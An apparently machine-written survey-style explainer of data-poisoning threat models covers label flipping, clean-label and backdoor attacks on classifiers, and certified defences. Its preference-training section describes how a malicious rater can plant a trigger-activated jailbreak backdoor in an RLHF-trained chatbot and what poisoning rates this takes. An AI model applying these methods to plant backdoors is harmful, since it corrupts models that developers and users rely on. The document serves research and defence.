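# What a data-poisoning attacker is assumed to control: labels, inputs, insertions and the poison budget

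## What does a poisoning threat model say the attacker can do?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, changes or removes some of the training examples but does not touch the finished model. The developer then trains as usual and builds the fault into the model. Spammers do this to email filters. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) reports at least four large attempts to skew Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018, all by people reporting masses of spam as "not spam".

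How dangerous poisoning looks depends on what the attacker is assumed to be able to do. Researchers state these assumptions in a threat model, which *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) defines as "a profile of attackers, describing motivation and capabilities". The capabilities matter most. For example, the claim that "corrupting 1% of the data is enough" has a different meaning if the attacker wrote that 1% from scratch than if the attacker could only relabel it. For large language models, it also matters whether the limit on poisoned data is a share of the training set, which allows more poisoned examples as the set grows, or a fixed number of examples. That choice affects whether bigger models look safer or more exposed.

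### Training data and the attacker's goals

A training set is the collection of examples from which a model learns. In classification, each example pairs an input, such as the text of an email, with a label, the answer the model should give ("spam" or "not spam"). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a loss, which measures how far the model's answers are from the labels. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) give the squared error, the square of the difference between answer and label, as a common choice of loss. Training usually relies on the assumption that future data will resemble the training data, and a poisoner breaks this assumption.

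Language models learn from text that software has split into tokens, pieces about the length of a word or shorter. A document is one continuous text, such as a web page. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large collection of documents, so the labels come from the text itself. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, often instructions paired with good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare candidate answers, and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer. An attacker may be able to poison the data at any of these stages. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) write that attackers can reach pretraining data through the public web and might reach fine-tuning data through outside contractors, though they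 add that researchers have studied the contractor route less.

Attackers also have different goals. An availability attack lowers a model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the output on one or a few chosen inputs and needs no special mark in them. A backdoor attack teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, the trigger, so the attacker has to both tamper with the training data and later submit an input containing the trigger. This division follows *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), which calls availability attacks "indiscriminate". Older papers divide attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues classed making a filter block one particular legitimate email as an availability attack, because it denied the victim a message, but in the later vocabulary it is a targeted attack.

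### The reachable training sets

Call the clean training set $D$. A capability assumption amounts to a collection $R(D)$ of training sets: all those into which the attacker could turn $D$. The developer trains on whichever one the attacker picks, and the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{D' \in R(D)} \; G\big(\theta^*(D')\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(D') \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)\in D'} \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big).$$

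Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label, $f_\theta$ the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ the loss. The right-hand half is the developer's ordinary training, which finds the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest total loss on the data. In the left-hand half, the attacker chooses, from the training sets within reach, the one whose trained model scores highest on the attacker's goal $G$. The optimisation has two levels because the attacker can influence the parameters only through the training data.

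Changing the attacker's goal changes only $G$. For an availability attack, $G$ is the model's loss on clean test inputs. For a targeted attack, it measures how firmly the model gives the wrong answer on the chosen inputs. For a backdoor, it is high when the model gives the attacker's answer on inputs with the trigger and behaves normally on inputs without it. Cinà and colleagues fit all three kinds of attack into one such formulation. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, describes the basic way to solve it, which is to train the model until it converges, use the result to improve the poisoned examples, and then train again. Repeatedly training a deep neural network takes a lot of computation, so attackers approximate that step.

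If one attacker can reach every training set that another can, the first attacker's best result is at least as good as the second's for any goal. The best training set that researchers find in an experiment may fall well short of the best one in $R(D)$, so a failed attack is only weak evidence that the capability is harmless.

In data poisoning, the attacker changes only $D$ in the formula and leaves the training procedure to the victim. Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, reserve the term "model poisoning" for attackers who alter the procedure, for instance by replacing the loss function. Model poisoning assumes a much more powerful attacker, but some papers simply call it "poisoning".

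### Three attackers, one spam filter

Three parameters are usually enough to describe which training sets an attacker can produce: which part of an example the attacker can change (input, label or both), whether the attacker can insert, modify or delete examples, and how many examples the attacker can affect. The limit on that number is the poison budget, stated either as a share of the training set (the poisoning rate) or as a number of examples (the poison count).

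The examples below use a spam filter trained on 10,000 emails, half of them spam. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) used a training set of this size in its main experiment, which attacked the open-source filter SpamBayes. The sender's budget of 101 emails comes from that paper, and the other budgets are illustrative.

| Attacker | What can change | Operations | Budget | True of every reachable training set |
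|---|---|---|---|---|
| User who presses "not spam" | Labels, from spam to not spam | Modification | The 50 spam emails in the user's own mailbox | The same 10,000 texts |
| Sender who writes emails | Body text of new emails | Insertion | 101 emails | All the original emails intact, every new one labelled spam |
| Insider who edits the archive | Text and labels | Insertion, modification, deletion | 101 emails | At least 9,899 original emails intact |

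The user's fifty independent choices give $2^{50}$ possible training sets, about $10^{15}$, but none of them contains a sentence that was not there before. Pressing "not spam" makes the words of existing spam look innocent, which helps similar spam through, but it gives the user hardly any means of getting ordinary mail blocked. Whether such a user is plausible depends on the product. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011), Huang, Joseph and colleagues found it hard to believe that people would deliberately mislabel mail in a filter serving only themselves or a small organisation, but they expected it on web-based mail services, where many users may be malicious. A developer can also shrink the poison budget. Bursztein recommends limiting how many examples each user can contribute, but he also describes a black market in accounts that has grown up around rate limits in general, and an attacker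 with several accounts can exceed a per-user limit.

The sender has the opposite powers. Nelson and colleagues let their attacker write any message body but not the headers, and assumed that the victim always trains on the attack emails as spam. That sounds harmless, since the label is correct. The damage comes from the way SpamBayes scores each word $w$:

$$P(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

where $s(w)$ is the share of the spam emails in training that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the share of the legitimate ones that do. Suppose a word occurs in 50 legitimate emails and 5 spam ones. Its score is 0.09, comfortably innocent. Add 101 spam emails that contain it and the score rises to 0.68. A rarer word, found in five legitimate emails and no spam, goes from 0 to 0.95. (The filter then smooths these raw scores, which changes the figures somewhat.) One email can carry a great many words,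 so the sender can shift a whole vocabulary at once. In the experiment the 101 emails, 1% of the training set by messages though far more by words, degraded the filter so badly that the researchers judged most users would gain nothing by keeping it.

This sender cannot easily get spam delivered, because every email added counts as evidence that its words indicate spam. Nelson and colleagues remark that an attacker able to insert emails labelled as legitimate could mount more powerful attacks with that aim. The user and the sender each control something the other cannot, so which is more dangerous depends on the goal.

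The insider, who can add, alter or delete 101 emails, can produce any training set that the sender or the user could, and so does at least as well as either. The insider can also make changes that neither of them can, such as deleting the legitimate emails that contain a competitor's name, which leaves the filter with no evidence that the name appears in legitimate email.

### How the parameters entered the literature

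In a 2006 paper, Barreno and colleagues classified attacks on learning systems along three axes: influence, the kind of harm, and whether the attacker had a specific victim in mind. On the influence axis, a "causative" attack alters training through the training data, while an "exploratory" one only probes or evades a system that has already been trained. This made capability close to a yes-or-no question of whether the attacker could influence the training data. In their 2010 paper, they kept the axes but asked for more detail, including what fraction of the training data the attacker controls "and to what extent". They also observed that where people carefully label the data by hand, one can sometimes assume that the attacker does not choose the labels. When in doubt, they preferred to overestimate the attacker, a practice they took from computer security.

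Huang and colleagues then separated two shapes of control. In their insertion model the attacker has complete freedom over a small number of data points, as a spammer does. In their alteration model the attacker can touch any or all of the points but only to a limited degree. They used it for a detector that watches traffic volumes in a computer network, where each data point is a slice of time that other people's traffic also fills. The budget there is an amount of added traffic, and counting examples would make no sense. They also asked which class of data the attacker can affect. Outsiders usually produce only malicious examples, and they left insiders who tamper with benign ones to future work. (Learning theorists had been studying adversaries who control a fraction of the examples since the 1980s.)

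*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) states the two-level problem explicitly. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes by as wide a margin as it can. The paper's attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, and may add a single point with a fixed label. The attack starts from a copy of a real example with its label flipped, then moves the input in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the retrained classifier's loss on a separate validation set. The researchers tested it on handwritten digits, with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%.

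Researchers still vary what the attacker can change within this framework. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) keeps the goal of earlier work, which is to make a regression model, one that predicts numbers, as wrong as possible on validation data. The attacker in the earlier work fabricated whole data points, but here the attacker may only shift the numerical labels of real points, within a total budget.

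### Why success rates do not compare on their own

Papers commonly report an attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. The highest rate does not necessarily indicate the worst threat, as the early experiments show.

In the attack by Biggio and colleagues, the budget stays at one added example throughout. At the first step, that example is a real image with the wrong label. By the last step, the attacker has also changed the pixels, and the error is significantly higher. If both results were labeled only "one poisoned example", a reader would think the second attack was cleverer, when the difference is that its attacker could edit the input.

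The attacker's knowledge can matter as much, even when all three parameters are fixed. Barreno and colleagues tested a sender who wants one specific legitimate email blocked and can guess only some of its words, with attack messages making up 1% of an inbox of about 1,000. When the attacker guessed 10% of the words, 78% of the target emails still passed as legitimate. That fell to about 6% when the attacker guessed half the words, and to zero at 90%. A threat model therefore has to specify both what the attacker knows and what the attacker can change.

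The measured success rate also depends on what counts as success. SpamBayes can mark an email as "unsure" as well as spam or legitimate. In the same series of experiments, attack emails built from an English dictionary, again at 1%, led the filter to mark 12% of legitimate mail as spam and another 23% as unsure. The success rate is 12% or 35%, depending on whether an unsure verdict satisfies the attacker. Budgets aren't comparable across different systems either. Huang and colleagues report that an attacker who raised average network traffic by 10% got 28% of later attacks past the detector, compared with under 4% without poisoning. That 10% increase in traffic can't be converted into a number of emails.

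A fairer comparison holds the goal, model, dataset, attacker's knowledge and permitted changes fixed, and then measures the poison requirement, which is the least poison that achieves the goal. Fendley and colleagues similarly treat efficiency, the relation between the amount of poisoned data and its effect, as a separate metric from the success rate. They also found "stealthiness" used both for poison that is hard to detect and for a low limit on how much data the attacker may poison, so papers that appear to measure the same property may be measuring different ones.

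Souly and colleagues assume an attacker who can modify a fixed number of training examples in any way, to plant a backdoor that stays hidden when the trigger is absent. This attacker has far more freedom over each example than the 2008 spammer, who could not choose a label or write a header.

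## What can an attacker do by changing labels alone?

A label-only attacker can change the answers in a training set but not the inputs they belong to. The spam-filter user who presses "not spam" is one. With $n$ training examples and a budget of $B$ labels, such an attacker can reach

$$R(D) = \Big\{ \{(x_i, y_i')\}_{i=1}^{n} \;:\; y_i' \neq y_i \text{ for at most } B \text{ of the } n \text{ examples} \Big\}.$$

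Every input $x_i$ stays as the developer collected it. The attacker can't add an example, draw a mark on an image or reword an email. Changing labels can still ruin a classifier's accuracy. It can also plant a backdoor without the usual method of inserting the trigger into many training examples, but this takes much more preparation than ruining accuracy.

### Who controls labels but not inputs?

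Developers often collect inputs themselves and pay other people to label them. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) gives the example of ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million images labelled by workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Anyone can sign up, and honest workers make many mistakes, so a colluding group could go unnoticed. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) considers a dishonest labelling company instead. It cites an estimate that 30% of a Google dataset of emotions is severely mislabelled, which suggests that a few hundred deliberate errors would be hard to notice.

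User feedback is another route. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues (2022), in *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination*, mention PDFRate, an online detector of malicious PDF files that can ask users to confirm its verdicts and then learn from the replies. (A user who also uploads the files controls inputs as well, and so is more than a label-only attacker.)

Labels can also come from another model. In knowledge distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate the answers of a "teacher". An attacker who supplies a corrupted teacher sets the label of every training example. The attacker can also use graded labels, such as 70% truck and 30% deer, whereas a crowd worker has to pick one class.

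### Random and chosen flips

Classifiers cope fairly well with random labelling errors. Suppose that a share $p$ of the emails resembling a given one really are spam, and that every label has the same chance $\eta$ of being wrong. The share labelled spam is then

$$\eta + (1 - 2\eta)\,p.$$

Suppose random errors flip each binary label with probability $\eta$. A label with true probability $p$ then appears with probability $(1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p)$. As long as $\eta$ is below one half, this is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The majority label therefore stays correct, and with enough data a classifier that follows the majority makes the same decisions as before. An attacker would instead concentrate the flips in one region of the data, where flipping just over half the labels reverses the majority, so an attacker who can flip 10% of all labels can reverse the majority in regions that hold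 almost 20% of the data.

In 2011, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested both random and chosen label flips on support vector machines. For the chosen flips, they were more likely to flip a label if the original classifier got that example confidently right. They also coordinated flips across the two classes to rotate the boundary between the classes. They drew many random sets of flips this way and kept the most damaging one. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), chosen flips worked even against learners trained to be robust.

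Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012), in *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, replaced the random draws with an optimisation. Searching every combination is hopeless: there are about $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to flip 20 labels out of 300, and the researchers stopped an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. They solved an easier problem instead. Write $y$ for the true labels, $y'$ for the tampered ones, and $f_y$ and $f_{y'}$ for the classifiers trained on each. Let $g(f, y')$ be the quantity that training minimises, which is the loss of classifier $f$ on the labels $y'$ plus a penalty for complexity. The attacker looks for

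$$\min_{y'} \; \big[\, g(f_{y'},\, y') - g(f_y,\, y') \,\big] \quad \text{with at most } B \text{ labels changed.}$$

The first term is small when a retrained classifier can fit the new labels easily, and the second is large when those labels strongly contradict the original classifier's predictions. The best flips for the attacker therefore strongly contradict the original classifier but are consistent with one another, such as giving a whole cluster of points the same wrong label.

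To choose which labels to flip, the algorithm gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 for how far its label has flipped. It trains a support vector machine on the weighted labels, adjusts the weights to suit the new classifier, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes, usually within 5 to 10 rounds. Then it flips the labels with the highest weights, up to the budget. This took about three seconds for 300 examples.

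The researchers compared this attack with three simpler ones on artificial two-dimensional data, flipping 20 of 100 training labels each time. A linear support vector machine separates the classes with a straight line, while one with an RBF kernel, which measures similarity by distance, can draw a curved boundary.

| Test error (%) | No flips | Random flips | Points nearest the boundary | Points furthest from it | Optimised flips |
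|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight pattern, linear | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 9.5 | 21.8 |
| Straight pattern, RBF | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 26.5 | 32.4 |
| Curved pattern, linear | 23.5 | 28.8 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 48.0 |
| Curved pattern, RBF | 5.1 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 12.9 | 40.8 |

In the first row, 20 random flips raised the error by a tenth of a percentage point, and 20 optimised flips raised it by twenty points. All the attackers have the same capability and budget, so the whole difference comes from which labels they flip. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues later added more attacks, one of which raised the error from 2.5% to 21.75% by flipping 10% of 200 labels.

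Label flipping did more damage on real data. On many of ten standard datasets, again with 200 training examples, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert raised the RBF classifier's error to 50%, no better than guessing, by flipping 10% of the labels. Outvoting the true labels region by region would account for only about 20% error, so the attack must also exploit the way this classifier learns. The researchers attribute this to the RBF kernel leaving the examples sparsely spread, so that each flipped label moves the boundary a long way.

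They also measured how the number of label flips needed to reach 50% error grows with the training set. For the linear classifier, the required share of labels stayed roughly constant, so the number of flips rose in proportion to the data. For the RBF classifier, the share also rose. With more data, the attacker therefore had to flip more labels, at least when the goal was to raise the classifier's overall error.

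Defences designed for a different attacker did not help much. Optimised label flips still badly degraded a support vector machine that Biggio and colleagues had adapted to tolerate random label noise. Other researchers had recommended bounded kernels, which limit how much an extreme input can influence the model. Xiao, Biggio and colleagues point out that this limit is irrelevant when the attacker changes no inputs, and they found that an RBF kernel, which is bounded, could even make the results worse.

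### Planting a backdoor without touching an image

A label-only attacker who wants a backdoor must use a trigger that the inputs already contain. Chen and colleagues found a way to do this in multi-label classification, where a model lists every kind of object in a picture. Their trigger is a combination of ordinary objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light in the same scene. The attacker finds the training images that contain the combination and falsifies their labels by leaving out the traffic light, adding a truck that isn't there, or calling the car a truck. After training, the model makes the same mistake whenever the three objects appear together. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model and can set off the backdoor with an unedited photograph.

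An attacker who changes only labels can plant a backdoor whose trigger is a combination of objects already present in some training images. Such attacks are called "clean-image", unlike clean-label attacks, in which the attacker changes the input and leaves a label that looks correct. In one set of experiments, the researchers falsified the labels of 280 images, about 0.35% of the training set. The attack succeeded on up to 98.2% of images containing the trigger. On MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, average precision on clean images fell only from 90.0 to 89.5 for one of the two models tested. The poison budget can't usefully exceed the number of training images that contain the combination. A rare combination gives too few examples to teach the model the backdoor, and a common one triggers it too often. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) extends label-only backdoors to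 general image classification, treating the backdoor as a shortcut that the model learns in place of the intended features.

Jha and colleagues set themselves a harder task. Their trigger is an artificial pattern, fixed in advance, that appears nowhere in the training data. Their attack, FLIP, has three steps:

1. The attacker privately trains "expert" models on a conventionally poisoned copy of the data, in which some images carry the trigger and the wrong label, and saves the parameters at many points along the way.
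2. Starting from those saved points, the attacker adjusts the labels of the clean images until a training step on them moves the parameters almost as a step on the poisoned images did. The labels at this stage are graded.
3. The attacker ranks the images by how strongly the adjusted label favours a wrong class over the right one, and flips the highest-ranked labels outright.

The victim sees only the third step's result, a set of untouched images with some wrong labels. If training on them follows nearly the same path as the expert's, the model ends up with nearly the same backdoor. The main experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ResNet-32, a modest image network. The table gives the share of truck images that the trained model classified as "deer" once the trigger was added.

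| Labels flipped | Share of training set | Faint wave over the whole image | Patches in the corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0.3% | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 | 1% | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 29.9% |

With the wave trigger and 1,000 flips, accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.4% to 90.7%. Flipping the labels of randomly chosen trucks took roughly ten times as many flips to create a comparable backdoor. FLIP's success depends heavily on the trigger, as the three-pixel column shows, and on the model. With the wave trigger and 1,000 flips, its success rate was 81% on a ResNet-18 and 48% on VGG-19, an older type of network.

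When a teacher model with an ordinary backdoor was distilled into a student, the trigger worked nearly every time on the teacher but only 0.2% of the time on the student, because the student trained only on clean images. A version of FLIP that keeps the graded labels did transfer the backdoor, and worked better than hard flips. So distillation, which people had regarded as a defence against backdoors, protects only against an attacker who hasn't prepared the labels for it.

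FLIP assumes an attacker who can do much more than mislabel images. The attacker can choose images from the entire dataset, train dozens of models beforehand, and add the trigger to an input later, whereas a crowd worker labels whatever images arrive. Jha and colleagues found that the attack still worked, though less strongly, when the attacker knew only part of the training data. Not knowing the victim's architecture weakened it less. Labels designed for a ResNet-32 gave 98% success on a ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips. Success fell to 40% when the victim instead retrained only the last layer of a large pretrained vision transformer, a different kind of image model.

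In *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, Dey and Islam (2026) reproduced the wave result with 1,500 flips, at a 99.7% success rate, but got only 32.4% with the patch trigger, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. Their patch changes nine pixels in one corner, whereas Jha and colleagues describe a patch in every corner, which may explain some of the gap. A near-perfect success rate for one trigger does not carry over to another that looks similar.

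Because the attacker can't change the images, the defender can also use them to look for false labels. A common check compares an image's label with the labels of similar images. Dey and Islam first ran it on features (the numerical summaries a network computes from an image) from the poisoned model itself. The check ranked a flipped example as more suspicious than a correct one only about 55% of the time, where chance is 50%, because the model had learned to fit the false labels. With features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without those labels, it did so 97% of the time. For trucks and deer, a related check on the DINOv2 features removed the backdoor but also deleted 6% of the training data. On three harder pairs of classes, about a quarter of the attack survived, and an attacker who knew about the check could choose flips that evaded it.

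### How many flips can a model be guaranteed to withstand?

Experiments with known attacks can't rule out a better attack. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) instead proves that no choice of up to $r$ label flips can change a given prediction.

The idea is to add label noise deliberately. Imagine taking the training labels, tampered with or not, and flipping each one independently with probability $q$. Train a classifier on the result and note its prediction for one test input. Over all possible random flips, the predictions form a vote, and the final classifier gives the majority answer. If an attacker changes only a few labels, the noisy training sets that result look much like the ones the developer would have had anyway, so a lopsided vote can't reverse. With two classes, if the winner has a share $p$ of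 the vote, the prediction is safe against any $r$ flips that satisfy

$$r \;\le\; \frac{\log\big(4p(1-p)\big)}{2(1-2q)\,\log\!\big(\frac{q}{1-q}\big)}.$$

With $q = 0.4$, for instance, a 90% majority guarantees the prediction against 6 flips and a 99.9% majority against 34. A tighter calculation certifies about twice as many. Raising $q$ makes it harder for a few flips to matter but also makes the vote closer, so the developer has to balance the two effects.

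Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid training all those classifiers by using a linear model fitted by least squares. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they can bound the vote mathematically without sampling. This makes the guarantee certain, whereas earlier uses of the technique gave guarantees that held with high probability. The method needs input features that the developer obtained without using the suspect labels, much like the check that worked for Dey and Islam.

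They tested it on Dogfish, a set of 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. Against an undefended model, an attacker who chose the flips separately for each test image could change more than 99% of the predictions with at most 23 flips, or 1.3% of the labels. Targeted attacks, like availability attacks, can therefore succeed by flipping only a few labels. The certified classifier was correct, and provably immune to 23 flips, on 81.3% of test images. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy was still 50% at 175 flips and stayed above chance up to 427 flips, just under 1% of the training set.

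The guarantee holds for any test input, including one with a trigger, so it also covers label-only backdoors. On CIFAR-10, however, its reach is modest compared with the number of flips FLIP needs. At 300 flips, FLIP already succeeded 55% of the time with one of its two stronger triggers and 95% with the other, though against an ordinary network rather than the certified classifier. A developer who wants the guarantee must also accept the simpler model and some loss of accuracy. When telling handwritten 1s from 7s without an attack, the certified classifier's accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended model.

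### When the label is a preference

In preference training, the label records which of two answers to a prompt the rater preferred, and flipping it marks the rejected answer as the preferred one. Chatbot developers typically use these comparisons for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

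*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a malicious rater who wants a chatbot to comply with any harmful request that contains a trigger. The rater writes harmful prompts, adds the trigger to them, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack on about 42,500 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

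The reward model was easy to corrupt. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, the 7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the safe answer on only 42.5% of triggered prompts, down from 73%, and was as accurate as before on clean ones. The chatbot was much more resistant, and at both model sizes the backdoor appeared in it only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100. Poisoning 3% was enough if the developer ran the reinforcement learning stage twice over the data, or if the attacker wanted harmful answers on only one topic. Rando and Tramèr suggest that RLHF may tolerate some poison because it already has to tolerate honest raters who often disagree. They think 5% may be impractical for a real attacker.

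This attacker can do more than change labels, because the rater also writes the prompts and can put the trigger in them. The trigger marks the poisoned comparisons as belonging together, so the attacker doesn't need to find examples that are already related. Rando and Tramèr got much the same reward model when they poisoned only the most harmful conversations as when they picked conversations at random. Without a trigger in the inputs, Jha and colleagues had to choose their images with great care. A rater who could only choose between answers would need a trigger that other people's prompts already contain, such as a topic, in the way that Chen and colleagues used objects already in the picture. The company can impose that limit, since Rando and Tramèr note that one person could write the prompt and another compare the answers. In the procedure they followed, the same person did both.

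Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the attack in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* "label-flipping", but it too adds a trigger phrase to the prompts. They compared RLHF with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. On a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters, swapping the answers in 2% of the comparisons gave 100% attack success under DPO. Under RLHF, the same kind of poison had almost no effect even at 5%, unless the attacker had also poisoned an earlier stage of training.

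That last result is hard to reconcile with Rando and Tramèr's, since 5% was enough for them. Their main experiments also included the poisoned data in the fine-tuning before RLHF, which could explain the difference, although they report that the attack works without this. The two papers also used different models and different measures of success. Rando and Tramèr scored the answers with a clean reward model, while Sanderson and colleagues counted harmful replies by hand.

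## What can an attacker do by changing inputs while labels stay correct?

A clean-label attacker can alter the inputs in a training set, but a person who checks an altered example must still agree with its label. This attacker needs no access to the people or systems that assign labels. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) points out that someone could leave altered images on the web for a data-collecting bot to pick up. Careful labellers would then give each image the label the attacker expected.

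The first backdoor attacks on neural networks used wrong labels, and researchers took several years to get comparable results with correct ones. Correct labels are harder to define for text, and in pretraining there is almost no difference between input and label.

### Controlling both input and label

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced backdoors in neural networks with an attacker who controls both inputs and labels. The attacker adds a trigger to some ordinary images and gives them all the label that the trigger should produce. Only the trigger explains why a picture of a dog is labeled "bird", so the network learns to rely on the trigger. In *BadNets* the attacker also trained the network for the victim, so the number of poisoned images hardly mattered.

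In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who could only add data and who knew neither the model nor the existing training set, which held about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people for face recognition. The attacker added 57 photographs of people in one particular pair of glasses, a poisoning rate of about 0.01%, all labelled as the same target person. The trained system then identified more than 90% of test photographs with those glasses as the target. Five added images were enough when the backdoor only had to work for slightly noisy copies of a single photograph.

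The attacker could also blend the glasses into the training photographs at 20% opacity, which made them hard to notice, and still use ordinary glasses at test time. So a full-control attacker can hide the trigger from a reviewer, but the wrong label remains visible. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) tested how easily wrong labels expose such an attack. They put 100 poisoned images into CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, and used it to rank the whole training set by how badly each image fitted its label. About 20 of the 300 most suspicious images were poisoned, and those 20 were plainly mislabelled.

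### A limit on pixels as a second budget

For images, researchers usually describe the clean-label attacker with two limits:

$$R(D) = \Big\{ \{(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i)\}_{i=1}^{n} \;:\; \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \text{ for all } i, \;\; \delta_i \neq 0 \text{ for at most } B \text{ examples} \Big\}.$$

The labels $y_i$ stay fixed, and $B$ is the poison budget. The second limit, $\varepsilon$, applies within each image. An image is a grid of colour values from 0 to 255. The attacker adds $\delta_i$ to these values, and $\|\delta_i\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value. With $\varepsilon = 8$, no value changes by more than 8.

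Without the second limit, the clean-label restriction would constrain the attacker very little. An attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a fish, keep the label "dog", and so produce a mislabelled fish. Complete control of the input therefore gives the attacker control of the label too, at least for labels that already occur in the data. The attacker's power grows with $\varepsilon$, from none at 0 to nearly full control at 255.

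The limit only approximates what a human reviewer would accept, and papers measure it differently. Turner and colleagues cap the overall size of the change (the square root of the summed squares) and then inspect the results. Shafahi and colleagues mostly use a penalty that discourages large changes without forbidding them.

### Feature collision

Shafahi and colleagues studied targeted attacks. The attacker picks one test image, say of a fish, and wants the model to call it a dog. Let $\phi(x)$ be the features that a network computes for image $x$ just before its final layer, $t$ the fish image, and $b$ an ordinary dog image. The poisoned image is

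$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(t)\|^2 + \beta\, \|x - b\|^2.$$

The first term pulls the image towards the fish in the network's feature space. The second keeps it looking like the dog to a person, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. The attacker starts from the dog image and alternates between making a small change that brings its features closer to the fish's and moving the pixels partway back towards the original. The result looks like a dog, so a labeller marks it as a dog. When the developer trains on it, the classifier learns a boundary that puts that point in feature space on the "dog" side. The real fish lies at almost the same point, so it ends up on the "dog" side too.

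In the researchers' first experiment, the victim kept a pretrained network fixed and trained only its last layer on 1,800 images of dogs and fish. The attack succeeded with a single poisoned image in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target, and average test accuracy fell by only 0.2%. The success rate was the same when no colour value could change by more than 2. But the setup favoured the attacker, who knew the network's parameters. The last layer also had 2,048 weights for 1,801 training examples, so it could fit all of them, including the poison.

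In tests on CIFAR-10, a single poisoned image failed when the victim retrained all the layers. Retraining changed the early layers, which moved the poisoned image back among the images it resembled and left the target where it was. To prevent this, the researchers made 50 poisoned images from 50 different originals and overlaid the target on each at 30% opacity. The success rate rose to about 60% for one pair of classes. It's debatable whether such images still count as clean-label. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) classes the overlay as "watermarking" and contrasts it with clean-label attacks, because a supervisor can easily detect it.

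### Gradient matching

Geiping and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on a network trained from scratch, where the attacker can't know the features in advance. Their method uses the gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the model's parameters. If the attacker could add the target image $x^t$ with the wrong label $y^{\text{adv}}$, training would move the parameters towards that mistake. A clean-label attacker can't add it, but can alter other images so that training on them moves the parameters in nearly the same direction. The attacker minimises

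$$1 - \cos\Big( \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x^t),\, y^{\text{adv}}\big), \;\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big) \Big),$$

where $P$ is the number of poisoned images and the cosine is 1 when the two directions coincide. FLIP, the label-only backdoor attack, imitates poisoned training steps too, but by adjusting labels.

The attacker takes an ordinary trained model and selects $P$ images that already have the label $y^{\text{adv}}$. The attacker then adjusts their pixels in 250 small steps, cutting back any change that exceeds $\varepsilon$, and repeats the process from eight random starting points to find the best result. During the adjustment, the attacker also randomly shifts and flips the images, because victims commonly do this in training. When the attacker skipped this step and the victim used shifts and flips, the success rate fell from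 100% to 32.5%, and including the step raised it to 91%.

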